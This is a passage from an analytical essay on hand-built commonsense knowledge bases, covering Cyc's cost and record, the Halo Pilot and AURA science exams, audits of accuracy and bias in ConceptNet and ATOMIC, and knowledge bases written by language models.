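This does not show that general theorem provers are useless, because this one received only the queries that every special reasoner had failed on. But it does limit how useful CycL's expressiveness is, because Cyc can draw only the conclusions that some special reasoner can reach, no matter what the staff can state in CycL.

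### What it cost

Lenat and Marcus estimate that a staff of around 50 spent about 2,000 person-years over four decades producing Cyc's tens of millions of assertions. Liu estimates the cost at $200 million.

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues planned on a large team and warned that the project might not survive without one. Cycorp did survive, but when it tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of management grew longer.

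According to the 1985 argument, new knowledge would become cheaper to add. Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. The totals in the same essay suggest higher costs but a similar fall. Cycorp had spent about $60 million by 2002 and had 1.5 million assertions in 2001, or roughly $40 each. The remaining $140 million paid for about 28.5 million more, at roughly $5 each.

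A fall of seven or eight times is consistent with the prediction, but the later assertions may also have been easier to enter. An early estimate was 80 minutes per general rule, including testing. A lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour into a database of terrorist groups and attacks that Cycorp built between 2004 and 2008. At 80 minutes each, 30 million assertions would have taken about 20,000 person-years, ten times the effort that Cycorp reports. Most of them must have taken far less work than the early rules, which is hard to reconcile with the description of Cyc as almost entirely hand-written general rules. The early spending also covered the software and the change of language.

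The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much Cyc covers. It would take around a hundred million assertions to record that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. Lenat therefore called the exact count a red herring in 1995. His view is reasonable, but no other public measure has replaced the count.

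### Demonstrations and customers

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, visited the project in 1994 and wrote one of the few reports on it by an outsider. Liu searched the literature for English sentences that someone had translated into CycL and found only four, all simple and unambiguous. One of them, "A girl is on a white lounge chair", comes from Pratt's report.

The team itself reported a more impressive result that year, saying that Cyc's grammar software could handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. But working out a sentence's grammar is only a step towards stating its meaning in CycL, and twelve years later Cycorp was getting the whole translation right about half the time.

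Some early demonstrations of Cyc did not depend much on reading English. In one, Cyc matched a search for "an adventurous man" to a picture of a rock climber by reasoning from the picture's caption. In another, described by Lenat, it checked personnel records against common sense and flagged employees who seemed to have started work before they were born, or who were listed as their own emergency contacts. Lenat also proposed using Cyc as a final check on whether the output of speech recognition software made sense. Such a check is verification in the sense used for language models today, though Lenat was thinking of errors made by other software.

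Cycorp made its money from contracts. Liu estimates that about half of it came from US military and intelligence agencies until 2010, and that all of it has come from commercial work since 2016. Customers have included the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and the bank Goldman Sachs. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, meaning that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. That year a new company, Lucid, set out to sell Cyc more widely. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid was developing a personal assistant and working with banks.

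Lucid was also working with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group that had used Cyc since 2007 to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart) and get a list of patients, with the reasoning behind each choice. The doctor had to help translate the query into CycL by picking from fragments that the software suggested.

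Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland work had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in its knowledge base. This is the best evidence that a shared knowledge base saves work on new projects. However, it comes from Lenat himself, and the 95% figure does not show how many of the reused assertions were common sense rather than grammar or vocabulary.

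Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp was still advertising Cyc when Liu wrote in 2025, though it had long since withdrawn the free version, OpenCyc. Liu asked Cycorp how large Cyc was, who led the company, whether it had run standard tests and whether hospitals still used Cyc, but received no reply.

### Failure, or half of an answer

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It never learned by reading, hardly anyone outside Cycorp used it for research, and it has no results on public benchmarks. The chemistry examination it took in the early 2000s was a private trial. Liu also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary database and expert-system work of the kind IBM and Oracle sell, with no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage.

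The essay is openly hostile and relies in places on anonymous comments by former employees, but friendlier critics had made the same complaint. Liu quotes a 2015 passage in which Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so an outsider could hardly tell what it had achieved. Marcus nevertheless joined in defending Cyc in 2023.

Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc mainly for what it can do that language models could not. It can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds and show the source of every assertion used. It can also answer questions that nobody would think to write down, such as how many thumbs one of Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. They report no test scores, and they concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too shallow or narrow, that it is often too slow, and that ChatGPT handled English much better.

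Liu's best argument is that Lenat came close to contradicting himself about reading. For decades Lenat maintained that a program could not understand language without hand-built common sense, and he dismissed attempts to learn it from data as a search for a free lunch. Yet in 2023 he and Marcus hoped that language models, which have no hand-built common sense, would translate English into CycL so that Cyc could learn from text. Liu's criticism seems right. Language models now routinely work out who "they" are in the sentence about the police and the demonstrators, so hand-built common sense was not necessary.

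A hand-built store of commonsense knowledge may still be useful, because a program that learns to write good English without one can still make errors that the store would catch. This was the point of Lenat and Marcus's proposal.

### Five ways to join Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus made five suggestions:

1. Use Cyc to catch false statements. Cyc and the language model would play devil's advocate, each trying to explain the opposite of what the other had asserted.
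2. Use Cyc to write training text. It could generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for people to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. With better English it could also remove falsehoods from a model's training data.
3. Use the language model to expand Cyc. The model would translate sentences into CycL, and Cyc would repair the translation and test whether it could already prove or disprove the result. Cyc can already turn its own assertions into passable English, so these pairs could serve as worked examples for the model.
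4. Use Cyc to draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model.
5. Use Cyc to explain and justify claims, with a source for each step.

Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had already tried something like the fifth with patients' genomes. Statistics linked many mutations to diseases, but most of the links were unreliable. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as one from a mutation to a protein, to a reaction that interferes with bone, to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually led to other predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check against patients' records. This is a good use of explicit reasoning because the explanations can be tested. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many passed.

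Catching false statements, expanding Cyc and following a conversation all require translating English accurately into CycL. Cycorp had tried for decades to automate this translation and failed. GPT-3's one published attempt contained serious mistakes, though language models have improved enormously since then. Using Cyc to write training text avoids the problem because it only requires translating CycL into English. The genome project also avoided it, because its hypotheses came from a database. But some of the statements Cyc derives from defaults will be false, so a model trained on billions of them would learn Cyc's errors as well as its common sense.

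### What one secretive project can prove

Lenat originally forecast that Cyc could start learning from text once it had about a million assertions, and a 1991 press report put the figure at ten million. Cyc has passed both figures, but in 2023 its staff were still checking every new assertion by hand, which is strong evidence against the forecast. Cyc's history also shows that a small team can maintain a knowledge base of this size for decades and earn a living from it, which many researchers would have doubted in 1984.

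We cannot tell from Cyc's history which part of the plan was at fault, because no second team tried the same idea with a different language or steadier funding. The knowledge base may have been too small, the representation language too complicated or the reading software too weak. Contract work also pulled the staff away from the main goal. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go.

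Cycorp's secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating Cyc's coverage and error rate, and therefore how much it could help a language model. Cyc has a poor record on learning by reading, but a knowledge base that cannot grow by itself might still catch a model's errors.

In 1995, Lenat asked how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked common sense. "Nobody knows," he wrote, adding that experience would decide. Building the same application with and without Cyc's common sense and comparing the results would test this. Liu quotes a former employee who suspected that an ordinary database would have delivered most of what some customers were paying for, but Liu searched for a published comparison and found none.

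## Graded examinations of hand-built systems

The closest substitute for a comparison with and without Cyc's common sense is a chemistry examination given to Cycorp's software and two rival systems. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for it through his company Vulcan, which hoped to create a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers.

A project history depends largely on what the builders chose to report. In an examination, rival systems answer the same unseen questions, and people with no stake in the outcome mark the answers. Vulcan (2003) announced that all three systems had done "strikingly and surprisingly well", and also released the software and the detailed results, so outsiders could check far more about these systems than about Cyc's commercial work.

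The US defence research agency DARPA had already funded trials of large knowledge bases, but with looser tests. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1996 to 2000, mainly tested whether teams could quickly build a knowledge base of over 100,000 assertions that did useful work without breaking. A later programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to let subject experts enter knowledge themselves. One of its tests covered about ten pages of a biology textbook, but the questions did not come from an established examination.

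### How the Halo Pilot worked

Vulcan modelled its trial, the Halo Pilot, on Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, an examination American school pupils take to earn university credit. One team came from the research institute SRI International, the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. The others came from Cycorp and from Ontoprise, a German software company. Each team received about the same funding, according to the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*.

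The teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a university textbook that covered the quantities involved in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan chose these pages partly because they required no understanding of diagrams and no reasoning about uncertainty. It gave the teams 50 sample questions. After the four months, it cut off the teams' access to the systems and released 100 new questions.

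Each team spent two weeks translating the questions by hand into its own formal language, so the systems did not have to read English. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out facts that would help.

One question asked what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, describe how the SRI team's system answered it:

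1. Both substances are ionic compounds, which consist of a positive part and a negative part. The system therefore classified the reaction as one in which two compounds swap parts.
2. Swapping the parts gives nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
4. A product that does not dissolve is a precipitate, so the system chose "Nickel hydroxide will precipitate" from the five options.

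Nobody had entered this answer. The system put it together from separate rules.

Three chemistry professors marked the results independently. The 100 questions had 168 parts: 50 multiple-choice questions, 80 parts of detailed-answer questions (mostly calculations) and 38 parts of free-form questions, which tested general understanding. Each part could earn up to one mark for the answer and up to one more for an explanation in English.

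### Scores and the comparison with students

| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for correct answers | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Marks for explanations | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Time to run the examination | 5 hours | 2 hours | over 12 hours |
| Time after later changes to the system | 38 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 hours |

The professors differed in how strictly they marked, but all of them ranked the teams in the same order.

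SRI's answers earned 70% of the marks on multiple choice, 42% on the detailed questions and 35% on the free-form ones. Its explanations earned 51%, 34% and 22% on the same sections. Ontoprise did about as well as SRI on multiple choice, while Cycorp earned just over half the marks. Cycorp scored slightly higher than both on the detailed questions.

SRI easily won the free-form section, which was deliberately hard. Some of its questions went slightly beyond the syllabus, and some required a limited amount of common sense, so Cycorp might have been expected to do well. If Cycorp got just over half the multiple-choice marks and slightly beat SRI on the detailed questions, it can have earned only a few of the 38 free-form marks, given its total.

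Barker and colleagues estimate that SRI's 49% corresponds to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which is enough for credit at some leading universities. The average student scored 2.82. However, the students had to read the questions themselves, work against the clock and prepare for the whole course. The 67 pages used in a later trial, on much the same topics, covered only 11% of the AP chemistry syllabus. So the result shows that software could reach a passing standard on a small, carefully chosen part of the subject when people did the reading.

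### The cost of a page

Encoding cost each team around $10,000 a page, according to *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides by Greaves, Vulcan's director of knowledge systems research. At that rate, the 70 pages cost each team about $700,000, and a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million. *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry* (Angele, Moench and colleagues, 2003) puts the cost of encoding knowledge at about ten times that of writing the text.

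Angele and colleagues, who built the Ontoprise system, say they needed two person-years while each of the other teams needed four. But the breakdown that Barker and colleagues give for SRI adds up to 28 person-months, or about 2.3 person-years. Unless that breakdown leaves out a lot of work, Ontoprise saved much less effort than Angele and colleagues claimed.

Part of the money was spent on explanations. SRI's engineers wrote many rules twice, once in logic and once as an English template, and nothing ensured that the two versions agreed. The professors liked these explanations best, even though a template could in principle describe a different rule from the one the system had applied.

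Cycorp's software instead composed its English automatically from the steps of the proof. The professors rarely found mistakes, but they complained that trivial steps buried the important chemistry. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. Lenat and Marcus count the ability to show every step as one of Cyc's main advantages over language models, and it is useful for tracing an error. But most people probably won't read 16 pages to check one answer.

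### A much larger knowledge base and no measurable advantage

Cycorp came last, although its knowledge base for the examination, OpenHalo, was about a hundred times the size of its rivals'. Lenat had argued since 1985 that a large store of general knowledge makes software less brittle. On that view the additional knowledge should have helped, but Cycorp's staff could not demonstrate any measurable advantage from it. Ontoprise, which started from scratch and answered the questions with 41 chemistry concepts and 345 rules, beat Cycorp by seven percentage points.

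The size ratio depends on what one counts. OpenHalo had about 15,000 concepts and SRI's system had roughly 500 concepts and relations, a ratio of only 30 to 1, so the hundredfold figure presumably refers to assertions. OpenHalo was only part of Cyc. It combined 6,000 concepts from the free version, 8,000 from the full knowledge base and 1,000 new ones. Many of the 8,000 were there to help generate English.

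One of several possible explanations for Cycorp's result is its approach to multiple choice. The software tried to prove one of the five options, and if that failed it tried to disprove the others. Sometimes this left two or more options, which earned no marks. Engineers at SRI and Ontoprise avoided the problem by choosing a method for each question themselves. If Cycorp had matched their 70% on the multiple-choice section, its total would have risen to about 43%, almost level with Ontoprise, but that still wouldn't show any benefit from a knowledge base a hundred times larger.

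SRI also employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws before the engineers encoded anything. This probably helped SRI win, but it can't explain why Cycorp finished behind Ontoprise, since neither company used chemists.

The participants suspected that Cycorp's engineers had not managed to use what Cyc already contained. Four months is a short time to connect new chemistry to thousands of existing concepts. Cycorp also began by encoding the textbook's general principles to avoid tuning its system to the sample questions, but it had to redo much of that work when the questions required something different.

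The choice of subject seems at least as important. Vulcan had picked a nearly self-contained topic, and the people who translated the questions had already done most of the work that requires common sense. Everyday facts, such as that animals have heads, do not help with balancing a chemical equation. Some general knowledge did help SRI, which drew 10–20% of its knowledge base from an existing library. The most useful part covered properties and units of measurement, such as how to convert between units.

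The Halo Pilot therefore does little to show that common sense is useless, but it is good evidence that a bigger knowledge base is not automatically better. Size also slowed the reasoning, which accounts for some of the difference in running times. Greaves thought that reasoning systems gave worse results as they grew, whereas Google's search engine gave better results as it indexed more pages. A fairer test of common sense would have been to run OpenHalo twice on the same questions, once with its full knowledge base and once with only its chemistry.

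### Why the systems lost marks

Vulcan and the teams tried to find the cause of every lost mark. According to Greaves, most failures occurred because the engineers did not know chemistry well enough to represent it correctly. SRI's engineers, for example, wrote that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist would know is false. They also assumed that a question about an ionic equation must be about chemicals in solution, but one such question was about a chemical heated to 300°C.

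Ontoprise lost marks on one question because a typing error stopped a rule from producing its explanation. Other failures occurred when questions required the system to apply its knowledge in reverse. For example, it could calculate the acidity of a solution from a constant that measures the acid's strength, but it could not calculate the constant from the acidity. Angele and colleagues say that their translations covered every multiple-choice question and about 90% of the detailed ones, but only about 20% of the free-form section, where the types of question were new to them.

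All three systems failed badly on some questions that a good student would find easy. One was about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 placed in front of it. The subscript means three oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the 3 in front means three molecules. The systems contained this knowledge but had no procedure for comparing the two meanings. Another question was why the usual calculation, applied to a very dilute solution of a weak acid, gives a result that no acid could have. Answering it required a system to reason about the limits of its own method.

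These failures are what Lenat and colleagues meant by brittleness in 1985. Cycorp's additional knowledge did not prevent them.

### AURA and knowledge entered by scientists

Vulcan next set out to let scientists enter the knowledge themselves. The SRI, Texas and Boeing team built AURA for this purpose, and *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports how well it worked in biology, chemistry and physics. To describe a cell, a biologist drew a diagram with "cell" at the top and links to its parts, such as a nucleus. The biologist could also mark having a nucleus as enough to classify something as a eukaryotic cell. AURA then turned the diagram into logic.

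An outside company, BBN Technologies, ran the evaluation. One experienced expert in each subject encoded between 44 and 78 textbook pages and tested the knowledge base on a set of known questions. AP teachers then wrote new questions.

| Subject | Known questions | All new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | over 70% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 73% | 18% |
| Physics | 70% or more | 36% |

According to the article's text, AURA answered more than 40% of the new questions correctly in both biology and physics, but the article's chart shows 36% for physics. The chart is more specific, so 36% is probably the figure to use.

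The chemistry score fell sharply for two reasons. The chemist had tuned the knowledge base to the known questions and neglected the rest of the syllabus, and AURA did not let users enter step-by-step procedures, which some of the new questions required. Someone who had seen only the 73% score would have badly overestimated how useful the system was. Any score on questions the builders have already seen, including scores on a company's own demonstrations, can mislead in the same way.

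BBN also tested newcomers, who had 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to encode the material. The researchers compared them with the experts on 50 new questions per subject that suited AURA's abilities, so these scores are higher than they would be on all new questions. In biology, a follow-up gave one of the better newcomers more time:

| Who entered the biology | Hours | Score on selected new questions |
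|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 120 | 21% |
| Same newcomer | 300 | 60% |
| Expert | 120 | 60% |
| Expert | about 600 | 76% |

The newcomer said that the extra time had given her a much better understanding of both AURA and her own knowledge base. With one person in each condition, this is closer to a case study than an experiment. The expert who needed only 120 hours to reach 60% had probably encoded the same pages before, since AURA had a single expert in biology. Still, the newcomer's rise from 21% to 60% is large enough to suggest that a short trial can make a method of entering knowledge look much worse than it is. The expert gained only 16 points from about 480 more hours.

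A team of three biologists in India then encoded the same pages and reached 75% on all the new biology questions, against 47% for SRI's expert. They divided up the syllabus, and one member combined the contributions. Gunning and colleagues concluded, with reservations, that the team had outperformed SRI's expert. Their caution is reasonable because working conditions differed. SRI's staff had also already tested their own system on these questions, and they supported the team closely at first, so they may have passed on some of what they had learned. The result still shows that people outside SRI could learn the method and use it well. Cycorp had found that larger teams produced less, but three people sharing 44 pages are much easier to manage.

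AURA also reduced the labour per page. SRI's 28 person-months in the Halo Pilot come to about 64 hours a page, assuming a 160-hour working month. AURA's biology expert spent about 14 hours a page, and the system scored similarly on new questions. But the subjects differed, and engineers had prepared a general library and some basic biology in advance, so not all of the reduction came from the scientists.

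None of the experts scored above 80%, even on known questions. AURA could not, for example, interpret diagrams or reason about quantities in rough terms such as "more" and "less". Vulcan planned to encode a whole biology textbook next.

### What people contributed by translating the questions

The Halo scores measure how well the systems reasoned after people had interpreted the questions for them. *Capturing and Answering Questions Posed to a Knowledge-Based System* (Clark, Chaw and colleagues, 2007) notes that AP questions use complex language and often leave out knowledge that the reader has to supply. The person who translates such a question supplies that knowledge, perhaps without noticing.

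In the Halo Pilot, for example, one question described methane reacting with oxygen. Ontoprise's engineer translated this as methane burning, which gave the system the type of reaction. The committee raised a concern. But the rules allowed engineers to choose how a system should approach a multiple-choice question, a choice students had to make themselves as part of solving the problem.

AURA's users wrote their questions in a simplified English that the software could interpret. In a typical physics problem, a car accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds, and the task is to find how far it travels. The user had to write "A car is driving", give the initial speed, the final speed and the duration in separate sentences, and then ask for the distance of the drive. For a biology question about a cell seen through an electron microscope, the user had to recognise that the microscope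 was irrelevant and leave it out. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that AURA relied on its users for this kind of common sense.

The wording of a question could greatly affect the score. With the biology knowledge bases that newcomers had built, inexperienced questioners got scores 20% higher than the experts did. The researchers found that much of this gap came from questioners simplifying a question so that the system could answer correctly without making all the inferences that the original required. The questioners also knew the correct answers in advance, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. Ordinary users would not know the answers, so Gunning and colleagues regard the questioners' scores as an upper limit.

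## Audits of what commonsense knowledge bases contain

To audit a knowledge base, researchers draw a random sample of its statements, ask people whether each one is true, and look for statements that should be there but are missing. An audit covers only the statements, whereas an examination also tests the reasoning software and the people who translate the questions.

Auditors need access to a knowledge base's statements, which rules out Cyc. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) omits Cyc from its comparison of commonsense knowledge bases because Cycorp had ended its research licence and a commercial one cost over $1 million. ConceptNet is free to download, and several teams have audited it.

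### What an audit measures

Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 statements from each of four knowledge bases and turned them into plain English. Three paid workers rated each statement as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, far-fetched or never true, or invalid. A statement was accepted if at least two of the three chose either of the first two ratings. The 173 workers had first passed a test on six statements, some of them tricky. With 3,000 statements, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, but the workers agreed with each other only moderately well, which is a bigger source of uncertainty.

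The share of statements that raters reject is a first estimate of source error, the k in the formula for grounded error. It is probably too low, because a rating of "sometimes true" counts as acceptance. For example, one sampled statement is that a person who runs out of steam drinks some water. That is sometimes true, but an answer that relied on it could easily be wrong about a particular tired person. Users' questions also draw on some parts of a knowledge base more than others, so the statements they need may be more or less accurate than average.

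Coverage, the c in the formula, is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of commonsense facts to check against. Auditors instead compare one knowledge base with another, or with what people say when asked.

### From volunteers' sentences to 21 million links

Open Mind Common Sense began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 and opened to the public on the web a year later. Over 15,000 people contributed more than a million English sentences, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm". At first they typed whatever they liked. Later the website gave them templates with blanks to fill in, which made the sentences easier for software to convert into triples. ConceptNet is the graph built from these triples.

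ConceptNet then grew mainly by absorbing dictionaries. Of the 21 million links in version 5.5, Speer and colleagues took 18.1 million from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. The remaining three million or so include links from the Open Mind sentences, word games, a Japanese dictionary, the free version of Cyc and Wikipedia. The Open Mind sentences therefore supply at most about 14% of the links, and probably much less. Many of the other links record translations or word forms, such as "leaves" being a form of "leaf".

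Shen and Kejriwal (2020) sampled 4 million triples from ConceptNet 5.7 for *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*. More than a million of them used the relation RelatedTo, which means only that two terms are connected in some way. CapableOf appeared 2,146 times and LocatedNear 13 times. Hwang and colleagues found that 90% of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples concerned categories or vocabulary, leaving roughly 340,000 others. They considered 172,000 triples worth importing into their own knowledge base.

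So ConceptNet's total of 21 million links is a poor guide to how many commonsense questions it could help with. Speer and colleagues openly credit Wiktionary with most of the vocabulary, and the volunteers and games with much of the graph's character.

### What a single entry leaves open

Someone who looks up "car" in ConceptNet can follow a short chain:

1. (car, UsedFor, driving)
2. (driving, FormOf, drive)
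3. (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license)

Each link also has a weight, which the documentation defines as how strongly the link expresses the assertion. In a pilot study, Hwang and colleagues found that links with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable. But a weight is not a probability, and it doesn't indicate when an assertion fails.

The third triple needs that kind of hint. It doesn't record that the prerequisite is legal rather than physical, since people can drive without a licence, or that it applies on public roads, to people, in countries that issue licences. In Cyc, an ontologist could put the rule in a microtheory about traffic law. A checker using ConceptNet might flag the sentence "The thief had no licence but drove off anyway", even though it makes sense.

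The words are ambiguous too. Speer and colleagues give the example of "lead", which has a single main node for all its meanings. They chose this design so that programs could match nodes to ordinary text, which is just as ambiguous. Some links specify a part of speech, but the noun "lead" can still mean a metal or a dog's leash. A program that chains links through such a node can start with one meaning and finish with another.

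Negation causes a further problem. Shen and Kejriwal used a standard method to turn each term and relation into a list of numbers that reflects its place in the graph. Triples with the relation Desires were almost indistinguishable from triples with NotDesires, although a program trained for the purpose could separate them. A system that searches for relevant triples by numerical similarity could therefore retrieve triples that mean the opposite of the relevant ones.

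### Accuracy is high where people wrote the statements

Hwang and colleagues audited three knowledge bases besides ConceptNet. ATOMIC is a graph in which paid workers recorded what people want, feel and do before and after everyday events. ATOMIC 2020, the team's expansion of ATOMIC, has 1.33 million triples, including those selected from ConceptNet. TransOMCS contains 18.5 million triples that software extracted from web text.

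| Knowledge base | Accepted | Rejected | No judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense part) | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

TransOMCS is by far the largest of the four, but raters rejected more than half of it. Extracting common sense from text with the software of 2020 made the knowledge base larger but less accurate.

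Accuracy also varied by relation. In ConceptNet, raters accepted 96.3% of UsedFor statements, but only 77.5% of HasA statements and 71.9% of PartOf statements. Statements like "a dog has a tail" were therefore among the least accurate. In ATOMIC 2020, raters accepted only 82.3% of statements about the uses of objects, probably because the team had also asked for unusual uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Raters judged many of these far-fetched, though they are possible.

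A second team's audit gave a similar result. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had new raters judge 1,000 statements from seven of ATOMIC 2020's relations, and the raters accepted 86.8%. The first audit's scores for the same seven relations, weighted by size, average about 88%. The two teams shared several members and a method, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the ratings are repeatable than that they are correct.

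### Coverage is low, though nobody can say how low

Hwang and colleagues also checked how often a statement in one knowledge base appeared in another, after removing grammatical differences. Only 0.1% of ATOMIC's statements were in ConceptNet, and 0.3% of ConceptNet's were in ATOMIC. Matching by wording misses paraphrases, and ATOMIC covers social life while ConceptNet mostly covers physical objects, but the overlap is still very small. The team concluded that hand-built graphs will never cover all the situations a language program has to handle.

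*Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2021) compares the English part of ConceptNet with the network of word associations from Small World of Words, a project in which over 90,000 people saw cues such as "camping" and gave up to three words that came to mind for each. Only 6% of ConceptNet's links were in the association network, and 15% of the associations were in ConceptNet. Among the 71,000 terms that both contained, the association network had about 1.5 million links and ConceptNet had 691,000.

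ConceptNet also contains many obscure terms. Liu and colleagues could not find 24% of its terms anywhere in Google's huge collection of phrases from books, compared with 1.5% of the terms in the association network. They then used 3,487 short descriptions of everyday activities, such as growing vegetables, to measure how many links separated words that belonged together. The paths were shorter on average in the association network. "Water" and "garden", for instance, were one link apart there and two in ConceptNet.

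This is good evidence that ConceptNet has gaps in its coverage of ordinary life. It is weaker evidence that facts are missing, because associations aren't assertions. People associate "camping" with "hike", but that association is neither true nor false, so a checker could not use it to reject anything. Still, question-answering models gained about as much from the bare associations as from ConceptNet's labelled links, which raises some doubt about what such models get from a knowledge base.

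### Prejudice entered as common sense

Volunteers also entered their prejudices into ConceptNet. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, found triples such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). To measure how common such triples were, they listed 329 groups defined by origin, gender, religion or profession, and collected over 100,000 ConceptNet triples that mention them. They turned the triples into sentences, hid the name of the group and ran two classifiers, one to rate the sentence's emotional tone and the other to rate the regard it showed for the group.

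In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were clearly positive or negative in tone, and 3.4% were in regard. The shares were much higher in GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences taken mainly from websites, at 36.5% and 38.6%. These figures are averages, and groups differed widely. For some groups in ConceptNet, the share of statements showing negative regard reached 17%.

These percentages are rough. Mehrabi and colleagues asked people to label 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements, and the tone classifier matched their labels 83% of the time and the regard classifier 75%. But most statements are neutral, so a classifier can score well overall and still be poor at finding prejudice. The regard classifier caught 70% of the statements that people considered prejudiced, but people agreed with only 34% of its flags. It therefore flagged about twice as many statements as people did, while the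 tone classifier flagged about half as many as people did. The measures also count praise as a harm, because Mehrabi and colleagues consider a statement like "British people are brilliant" an overgeneralisation too.

A program trained on the graph can pick up the prejudice. The team tested COMET, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet triples to generate new ones. About 25% of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard, and one of its triples on nationality was (mexican, Causes, poverty). When the team removed every non-neutral triple and retrained COMET, the share of its statements that people rated neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but their rating for quality fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. The filter had evidently removed useful knowledge along with the prejudice, since many true statements are positive or negative.

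An ordinary accuracy audit would barely detect any of this, because a few thousand bad statements hardly change the average for millions. They could still badly distort answers about the groups they describe.

### Knowledge bases that language models write

COMET was a first step towards replacing the people who write knowledge bases. Given the start of a triple, such as (take a nap, Causes), it supplies an ending, such as "have energy". Hwang and colleagues trained a version on ATOMIC 2020 and tested it on events it had not seen in that training. Raters accepted 84.5% of its statements, against 73.0% for GPT-3, a model about 430 times larger that had seen only a few examples. In 2020, then, human-written triples could still add something that a huge amount of text had not. The team suspected that the model already had much of this knowledge and that training on the triples taught it how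 to express what it knew.

West and colleagues then had GPT-3 write the knowledge base itself:

1. They showed the model small batches drawn from 100 good examples of events, and it wrote 165,000 new ones.
2. For each event and each of seven relations, a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten endings. With duplicates removed, this gave 6.46 million triples.
3. People judged 10,000 of the triples, and the team trained a second program, the critic, to predict their verdicts.
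4. The critic discarded the triples it trusted least. One reject was that a person cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.

Raters accepted 78.5% of the unfiltered triples, a lower rate than for the human-written ones. The strictest filtering left 2.5 million triples and raised the acceptance rate to 96.4%. People now had to judge 10,000 statements instead of writing 600,000. But according to *CAR* (2023), question-answering models trained only on this larger, machine-written collection did no better than those trained on the original ATOMIC.

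GPTKB extends the idea from common sense to encyclopedic facts, so it is closer to Wikidata than to Cyc. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and prompted GPT-4o-mini to list all the facts it could about him as triples. Every person, place or thing in the answers became the subject of a new request, for ten rounds. This produced 101 million triples in 27 hours. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that this was a single run in one language from one starting point.

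The results contained obvious faults. Of 318,000 statements that one person was married to another, only 8,000 had a matching statement in the other direction. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. Both versions identified things by name alone, so they merged Munich the city and *Munich* the film into one entry, the same problem as with ConceptNet's "lead".

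*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which was built from GPT-5.1 and fixes much of this. Each entry has an identifier and a short description, and before adding a name the model compares it with similar existing entries. The eurozone had 365 members when entries were identified by name alone and 30 with the new method, still more than the actual 21.

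| Knowledge base | Author | Statements | Accepted or true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid specialists | about 30 million | no public audit | about $200 million |
| ATOMIC 2020, seven relations | Paid crowd workers | 0.6 million | 86.8% | about $40,000 |
| West and colleagues, unfiltered | GPT-3 | 6.46 million | 78.5% | about $6,000 |
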